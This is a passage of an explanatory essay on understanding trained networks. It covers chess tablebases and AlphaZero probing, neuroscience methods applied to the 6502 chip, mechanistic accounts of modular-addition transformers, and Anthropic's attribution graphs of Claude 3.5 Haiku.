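Chess officials changed a rule in response to the tables, even though players couldn't explain them. A player can normally claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to The Spectator, by 1991 the international chess federation allowed 75 moves for two bishops against a knight. It later went back to 50 for all endgames, so in a tournament the losing side can claim a draw in some positions that the tables list as wins.

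### Michie's human window

Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used the story of Thompson's table to argue that a correct program can still be in the wrong form for the people who rely on it. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains his idea by comparing four ways to play queen against rook that differ in how much they rely on memory instead of calculation.

| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person follow the reasons? |
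|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess and a search to the end of the game | Very little | Enormous | No | Yes |
| A goal for each kind of position, with a short search | Little | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| A move for each kind of position | Moderate | Little | Yes | Yes, if people recognise the kinds |
| A table of every position | About 4 million entries | One look-up | Yes | No |

A person can understand the rules of chess but can't search every line of play to the end in their head. With a printed table, the same person could easily look up the right move but have no idea why it was right. Michie's "human window" is the range of programs that a person can both carry out and understand. These programs don't demand too much calculation, and their knowledge comes in pieces people can remember and make sense of. For example, "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board" gives the player a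 goal that is easier to reach than the win itself and requires only a small search.

Michie cared about this because people have to supervise machines. van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. Its mill rolled hot slabs into thin sheet, and the rollers' speeds had to match or the whole line would stop at great cost. The company gave control to a computer and kept the human operators to step in if something went wrong, but they couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working correctly. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

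Van Emden and Vellino argue that cost also favours programs closer to the window. A full search needs a very fast processor and a full table needs a lot of memory, so the cheapest machine able to do the job will probably run something in between. They concede that this doesn't matter for queen against rook, since any computer on sale can store the whole table, but it does for complete games of chess. There are an estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions, so a table with ten bytes per entry would take 10⁵¹ bytes. Nobody can build a table that large, and searching to the end of the game is also infeasible.

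Every practical chess program therefore lies somewhere between the two extremes, but it may still fall outside the human window. Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, used a program to derive, from a table, a decision tree for one difficult judgement in a chess endgame. His best handwritten program was about 30 per cent less efficient than the tree, and on a harder problem the gap grew to 400 per cent. A tree can require little computation and still divide positions in ways no player would think of. A neural network likewise takes up far less memory than a table and needs far less calculation than a full search, yet its weights have no labels that a person could read.

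### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is such a network combined with a search. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess in 2017 but no human games and no list of patterns. For any position, the network outputs a number v, its forecast of the result, and a probability p for each legal move. The search uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. After each game against itself, training adjusts the weights to reduce

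(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and π is the share of its attention that the search gave to each move. The network thus learns to forecast results and to guess in advance what a search would prefer. In published matches AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly one for every 2,000 that Deep Blue examined. It could afford to search so little because its network judged positions and selected moves so well.

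McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside this network. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the team. They used a method called probing. A researcher takes many positions and records the network's activity z in one layer, along with the value c of some human concept, such as how safe the king is. The researcher then fits a simple formula to part of the data:

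c ≈ w · z + b

If the formula also gives the right values for new positions, the layer contains information about king safety in an easily readable form. The team repeated this test for each layer and for copies of the network from different stages of training, so they could show where and when a concept appears. They tested a broad range of concepts and found evidence that the network acquires human chess knowledge as it trains. Kramnik also compared how the network played the opening at different stages.

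A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Chess players often estimate a side's strength by counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. A probe can compute that sum from a plain list of the pieces on the board, without any processing by the network. A successful probe is stronger evidence only when the concept depends on how the pieces interact and the probe does better on a later layer than on the board itself. Probing also finds only the concepts researchers thought to look for, so a network could contain all of them and still get most of its strength from others.

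Even so, the result bears on an argument by Robin Hill, who doubted in her reply to Welsh that a network for recognising dogs should contain a unit for "wet nose". Her post for Communications of the ACM compares this expectation to the game Twenty Questions, which traditionally begins by asking whether something is animal, vegetable or mineral, though nobody thinks the universe is made of those categories. Western physicians once explained personality by the balance of four bodily fluids, and people today would be astonished to find those fluids represented in a network. Hill concludes that there is no reason to expect a machine to use the features people use.

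Hill anticipates one counterexample from language programs, some of which represent words as lists of numbers. If a researcher takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "male" and adds those for "female", the result is close to "queen". Hill doesn't find this surprising, because the program learned from human language and so reflects human categories.

AlphaZero is harder for Hill to explain that way, because it didn't learn from human games. Its network and human players could have arrived at some of the same concepts because the rules of chess reward them. An exposed king loses games no matter who is playing. Hill's argument overlooks that the rules of a task can give us a reason to expect shared features. Her argument is still strong for photographs of dogs, where nothing in the task makes noses more useful than the texture of fur. Her argument also allows for concepts in AlphaZero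 that no human player has thought of.

### Teaching new concepts to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for those concepts and tried to teach them to people. They published a later version in the journal PNAS in 2025.

AlphaZero's search produces a line of play it prefers and inferior lines it has considered. The team recorded the network's activity along both kinds, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for an inferior one. They then looked for a list of numbers v that separates the two:

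v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for each pair, with the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v as small as possible

Such a v is a candidate concept. It measures something more strongly present in the kind of position AlphaZero favors, and keeping the sum small limits v to a few parts of the network's activity.

Most candidates would be of no use to a chess player, so the team filtered them. They tested whether a concept was new by comparing the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept the concept if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. They then tested whether it could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the positions where the concept was especially strong, and kept it if this student then chose better moves in the others.

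Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated, and afterwards tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

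The evidence for this is thin. If each grandmaster had been as likely to do worse as to do better, all four would still have improved in one experiment out of 16. The experiment also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to unusual positions or realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. A second group could have spent the same time on equally difficult positions with no concept in common. If that group had improved as much, the concepts would not explain the improvement.

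The grandmasters also learned only from example positions and moves, without a written statement of the idea. If they did learn a concept, they showed it by applying it to new cases. They did not have to explain it to another player, who could then have tried the same positions. Until somebody does that, the grandmasters may have a skill they can use but not explain, like chicken sexers who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how.

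### How much of the program's strength the concepts carry

If the result of the grandmaster experiment holds up, people can learn at least some of the concepts a network uses that humans didn't already know, contrary to the pessimistic view that they can learn none of them. But the method selects concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so it favours the ones that are easiest to teach. Success with those is little evidence that people could learn the rest.

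The test positions were also ones where a concept applied most strongly. In a real game, the same concept might determine one move in 20 or one in 1,000, and the player would have to notice when it was relevant.

Chess ratings give a way to put a size on the question. The expected score of a player rated D points below the opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Suppose a program is rated 3,500 and a grandmaster 2,750. The grandmaster can expect to score about 1.3 points in 100 games against the program, counting a draw as half a point. If the new concepts raised the grandmaster's rating by 50 points, a great achievement at that level, the expected score would rise to only about 1.7, and the program would keep nearly all of its advantage.

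Researchers could also measure the share from the program's side. They could remove a concept from the network's activity,

z′ = z − (v · z / v · v) v

and let the altered program play the original. If removing ten concepts cost it 20 rating points out of a lead of 750, people would know that its strength lay mostly elsewhere. They would have to interpret the loss with care, since concepts may overlap and the network may get by without one of them because another does nearly the same job.

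Some of that strength may come from a kind of calculation inside the network itself. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. They changed the network's activity for one square of the board at a time and watched how its choice of move changed. In positions that required planning, activity for the square the player would move to on the following turn had an unusually large influence on the choice of the present move. A simple probe could also predict that later move with 92 per cent accuracy. The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a probe alone, though the researchers had chosen positions in which looking ahead should matter.

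The same year, Google DeepMind researchers trained a network to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, on positions from ten million games. Without any search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its 270 million weights somehow captured much of the benefit of the search Stockfish had used to make those judgements. An engineer can separate the search in a program like Deep Blue, which anyone can understand in principle, from the chess knowledge, but a network like this mixes the two in the same weights. A player who wants to learn from it therefore can't tell in advance whether a good move rests on an idea or on a calculation too long for a person to repeat.

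## A microprocessor and a small network with every part visible

Nobody can follow every number in a network that plays chess. In a much smaller system, researchers can record every part at every moment and alter any part. If they still can't explain how the system works, the reason can't be a lack of data.

### Neuroscience methods on the 6502 chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would reveal the design of the 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. The Apple I computer used the 6502, and the Atari video game console used a nearly identical version.

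A transistor is a tiny switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced how each chip's 3,510 transistors connect. A computer can use the resulting wiring diagram to simulate the chip well enough to run old video games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second it runs. Jonas and Kording used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

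Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as "add these two numbers", and decodes it to switch on the parts that carry it out. One of those parts is an adder. When it adds two binary digits, the sum digit is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and the carry is 1 if both are. A few transistors implement each rule, and a chain of these circuits adds longer numbers. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead them towards an account like this.

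They first did the equivalent of brain damage to the chip, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and breaking any one of about as many others made no difference. For another 200 transistors, the damage stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors belong to adders and other general-purpose parts. For example, a transistor might handle the carry between two particular digits. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs that carry while it starts, breaking the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, even though a fourth game might need it too.

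They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists compare a nerve cell's activity with what an animal sees. A few transistors switched most often at a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording give five examples, and they knew that none of these transistors directly controls brightness. They think the brightness probably varied with the stage of the game.

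Pairs of transistors showed very weak correlations, which suggests that they switch independently. But assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how many transistors in a sample of 64 would switch at the same time. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

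Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock signal, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip can't work without either signal, but someone who had learned only about these two would not know that the chip can add, or how it does so.

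These methods show which transistors are active together, or which ones a game needs. But the designers divided the chip by operation, so the same adder serves every game, and it is an adder because of how its outputs depend on its inputs. A game uses many operations at once as it starts, and the recordings do not separate them.

Complete data therefore was not enough to explain the chip. Neither was the simulator, though it predicts every switch of every transistor and so passes the first test of understanding. Like the owner of a chess tablebase, someone with only the simulator can't explain the chip and can learn the effect of a change only by trying it.

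Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using in 2017. An experimenter who controlled the code could make the chip repeat a single addition and see which transistors the addition needs. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could look for groups of transistors that follow the two rules. Researchers might also use better statistical methods to search for parts within parts or to compare several processors.

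Jonas and Kording admit that they also used the standard methods naively. A scientist who thought they had found a transistor specific to Donkey Kong would soon have tried another game. But Jonas and Kording didn't do the better experiments, so their work doesn't show how much of the design such experiments would recover. Their suggestion about adders also depends on someone having already thought of adders, and a brain or a trained network may contain parts for which people have no concept yet.

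### Addition as rotation around a circle

Mathematicians already had the concepts needed to understand one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 = 37.

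There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the rest correctly, an example of grokking.

The finished network has more than 200,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues noticed that its internal numbers rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs go from 0 to 112. Only five of the 56 possible frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in the later parts of the network.

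For each frequency, the network represents a number a by a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and 2π is a full turn. With k = 14, adding 1 moves the point by 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6 degrees. Adding 113 moves it by exactly 14 turns, which brings it back to where it was. Rotation therefore discards multiples of 113 automatically. To add b, the network has to turn the point for a by the angle wb, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the result:

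cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

At each frequency, the right answer scores 1 and all other candidates score lower. The network adds up each candidate's scores from the five frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

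Take 100 + 50 with k = 14. The number 100 lies at 140.2 degrees, after 12 full turns, and its cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640. The number 50 lies at 70.1 degrees, with 0.341 and 0.940. The formulas give

cos(w · 150) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(w · 150) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of the point at 210.3 degrees, where the number 37 lies. The score for 37 is therefore (−0.864)² + (−0.504)², which equals 1 up to rounding error.

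Frequency 14 alone hardly distinguishes 37 from 45, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn and the two numbers are neighbours on that circle. The other frequencies separate them. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Frequency k | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
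| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The answers 53 and 21 tie, and no wrong answer scores higher. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the network as several parallel computations that are ambiguous until they are combined.

### Checking the account by damaging the network

Formulas that solve the task may not be the ones the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues checked by removing parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss considerably. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so those had only been adding noise.

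They also identified ten weighted sums of the activity of the network's 512 neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of five frequencies. When they erased these ten quantities and left everything else, the loss rose to 5.27. Blind guessing among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance.

In a further test, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the neurons with short expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Such expressions fitted the other 79 neurons less well, and the researchers left them unchanged, so their account is incomplete.

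It did reveal something new about training. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well it would do without them. The network started to build its rotation method after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before its answers to new sums improved. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. The team still could not predict when that would happen.

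This account does well on the tests of understanding. It predicts how particular kinds of damage will affect the network, and it is short enough that a reader can use it to do a sum by hand. The trigonometric formulas correspond to Kepler's laws, and the five frequencies correspond to the six numbers that fix one planet's orbit.

### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, found that some networks add in a different way. The rotation formulas require a network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). A transformer can do this with attention, the component that sets how much each input contributes to the result. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in some of them, so that it couldn't multiply. The networks with constant attention also learned to add without mistakes.

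They call the rotation method the Clock and the other method the Pizza. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, as does the midpoint between 11 and 3. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7. All three pairs add up to 14, which is 2 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, like working out which slice of a pizza an olive is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

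The method has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the score of candidate c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. So a network's score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs if it uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock method.

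Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with constant attention but not in the ordinary one. When they restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. That network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

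Zhong and colleagues could make networks switch rather sharply from one method to the other by varying the strength of attention. But many networks used neither method cleanly. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the team left the analysis of those for later.

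### A common description

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers both methods. It comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about combining remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both.

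This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The number 113 is prime, so a network can't split the problem into exact remainders, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the sum 100 + 50, frequency 14 puts 37 next to 29 and 45, with 21 and 53 one step further away. Frequency 35 puts 37 next to 79 and 108. Combining the groups from several frequencies leaves only 37. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear answer grows only logarithmically with the modulus. They found this structure in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

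*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper, disputes that trained networks use the Clock method. The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained and examined the values entering the neurons. The Clock method should place every pair of inputs on the rim of a circle, and the Pizza method should spread the pairs across the disc inside it. In both networks, the pairs were spread across the disc. The researchers conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They experimented only with addition modulo 59, and independent confirmation would help because the two papers share most of their authors.

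If they are right, Nanda's account is correct about the circles at the start and the waves at the end but wrong about the multiplication in between. Yet the network worked almost as well when expressions containing such products replaced the 433 neurons. So a successful replacement doesn't prove that researchers have found the method the network uses.

A more demanding test is to build a working network from the account without any training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is possible and needs no multiplication of cosines. Each neuron computes

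max(0, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random angles. It then adds this value, multiplied by cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), to the score of each candidate c. With enough neurons, the network is almost certain to give the right answer. However, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves the same for three designs, two of which use square waves as well as or instead of cosines. So even someone who can build a network that adds may not know which design training produced.

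### Grading an account by the proof it allows

A person who knows how a network works should need fewer steps to prove that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to measure how good an explanation of a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

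Running the small network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but doesn't show how it works. The test takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues also described how the network works. It gives each input number an attention weight, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 7, 10, 40 and 42, the weight of 42 is about 12 times that of 40, and the weights of 7 and 10 are negligible. About 92 per cent of the attention therefore goes to 42, and the network outputs 42. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

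This account makes shorter proofs possible. Because of the way these transformers combine their inputs, a proof can check just the sequences with at most three different numbers and infer that the network handles related sequences correctly. A still shorter proof groups all numbers well below the maximum and assumes that they do as much harm as the worst of them could.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
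|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is far below the network's real accuracy. A proof has to assume the worst about everything an account of the network leaves out, so a short proof based on a poor account guarantees very little. Proofs therefore have to be judged on both length and guarantee, much as a description's length includes both the rule and its exceptions.

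Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Proofs that left less of the network unexplained tended to be shorter. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on the size of the numbers usually gave better guarantees for networks where that description was more accurate, although the relationship was fairly loose.

The copying component passes information about 64 possible numbers through a list of only 32 values. Gross and colleagues couldn't explain how it keeps the numbers distinct, so they had to carry out its full calculation instead of summarising it.

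Gross and colleagues had a different problem with small errors. The network computes its attention weights by multiplying several tables of numbers, and in the product the dependence on size is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Similarly, 100 errors of +1 or −1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but could add up to 100 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network cancel out. If so, the difficulty would grow with the number of layers, and people could have a good account of a large network without being able to turn it into a short proof.

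Gross and colleagues gained no important new insight into these networks from the proofs, because they had already worked out the explanation by ordinary inspection. A proof measures how good an existing explanation is, and this one covers only average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely.

### Several accounts that fit one network

The dispute over clocks and pizzas raises the possibility that several explanations fit one network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether a mechanistic explanation, which names an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs, is unique. It found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. It also found that several algorithms could match the network's internal computation perfectly, and that one algorithm could match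 it in several places.

Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. One method is to check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check that either the first is on without the second or the second is on without the first. The two methods always give the same answer, and a network with a few spare neurons may contain values that match the intermediate steps of both.

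Researchers have a stricter test than comparing answers. It comes from causal abstraction, a framework that defines when a simple model is a faithful simplification of a network (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*). Suppose researchers think a network for adding three numbers first adds the first two. They run it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 10 + 1 + 7. Then they take the activity from the second run that supposedly stores the subtotal, 11, and put it into the first run. If they are right, the network should now answer 11 + 4, or 15. They repeat this for many pairs of sums and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

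Researchers first have to find the subtotal, which the network may have spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues use gradient descent to search for combinations of neurons that make the swaps succeed. Their method finds structure that a neuron-by-neuron search misses, but it also gives researchers more freedom to make an account fit the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if researchers are free to use any mapping between a network's activity and the steps of an algorithm, then under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network perfectly. The paper also reports nearly perfect scores in experiments on networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm.

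One condition is that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer. The activity then retains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough mapping can itself carry out the algorithm. The probes of AlphaZero had a milder form of this problem.

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends this if researchers have reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise it suggests weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, so that a complicated mapping counts against the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

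Each proposal has a drawback. If an account fails with linear mappings, it may be wrong, or the network may store the right quantities in some other form. If complexity counts against a mapping, somebody has to decide how much. Testing the mapping on new data isn't enough either, because the unrestricted mappings also worked on inputs the researchers had not used to find them, and it is still unclear why.

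Nanda's account of the addition network meets the stricter standards fairly well. The ten quantities that carry the answer are linear, erasing them ruins the network, and their gradual appearance explains the course of training. A network with random weights would fail these checks. The account may still have the middle step wrong. Later researchers noticed this possibility because the Clock and Pizza methods lead to different predictions.

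Different accounts of the same network can be compatible. The overlapping-groups account doesn't specify how a network forms the groups, and the Pizza method is one way to form them. But if two accounts conflict, researchers have to find an input or an alteration to the network for which the accounts predict different results. They can't consult the designers' drawings, as an engineer unsure about a part of the 6502 can, because nobody drew plans for a trained network.

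## A large language model examined from the inside

The addition networks had a task that can be stated in one line, but users may ask a language model for a rhyme, a diagnosis or a sum, and nobody can list all the inputs it might get. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its small commercial model, arrived at particular answers. The researchers worked for Anthropic and could read and alter everything inside the model. In a post about the project, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company admits that it doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

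### A readable stand-in for the network

A language model is hard to understand neuron by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model has more concepts than neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Haiku study gets around this problem. The researchers train a second network to stand in for the model's neurons. It has far more units, called features, and only a few of them are active at once.

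A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token. At each layer, neurons read the list, compute something and add the result to it. If x(l) is the list that layer l reads, the features of that layer are

a(l) = φ(E(l) · x(l))

where E(l) is a table of weights and φ replaces anything below a threshold with zero. The features have to reproduce y(l), the numbers that the original neurons would have added:

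ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

The tables D let a feature from an early layer contribute to all later layers, so one feature can take the place of a long chain of similar ones. Training adjusts E and D to reduce

Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · s · a)

Here a is a feature's activity, s is the size of its output weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. The first sum is the copying error. Since tanh is zero for an inactive feature and never exceeds 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. A higher λ gives fewer active features per token and a less accurate copy, much as a shorter rule for the alternating string left more exceptions.

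The largest stand-in for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token, and its copying error is still about 22 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons with features. The most likely next token stayed the same in half of the cases, excluding easy ones in which the model gave its top token a probability above 80 per cent.

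To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amount back at every layer, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention. These corrections force the stand-in to give exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the account is right.

### From features to a graph

An attribution graph shows how one answer came about. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible next tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

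A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is how strongly s feeds into t when attention is held fixed. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that "Texas" adds 2 to the input of "say Austin", "capital" adds 3 and an error node adds 1. The researchers can then account for five sixths of the input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows between nodes. A program calculates how much each node influences the answer along all paths through the graph, then deletes the nodes with the least influence. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much these deletions reduce completeness, which is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph.

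| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in a graph of 27 nodes, but that leaves more than two fifths of the input unexplained. Other graphs keep hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into labeled "supernodes."

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

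The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

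When given a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected Haiku to improvise until it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the others or whether the stand-in had no feature for it.

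### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Its graph shows two parallel routes. On one, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results identify 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

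The "6 + 9" feature is an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network of this kind needs such intermediate features. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on above a threshold θ. Suppose one feature had to recognise every sum of 5 directly, and let g and h be what the first and second numbers contribute. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 it needs

g(1) + h(4) > θ and g(2) + h(3) > θ

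Adding the two and rearranging gives

[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 2θ

At least one of the brackets must exceed θ, so the feature would also switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the first result. The experiments support the claim that Haiku computes the last digit by a separate route, but researchers can't use this account to predict exactly how disrupting that route will change the answer.

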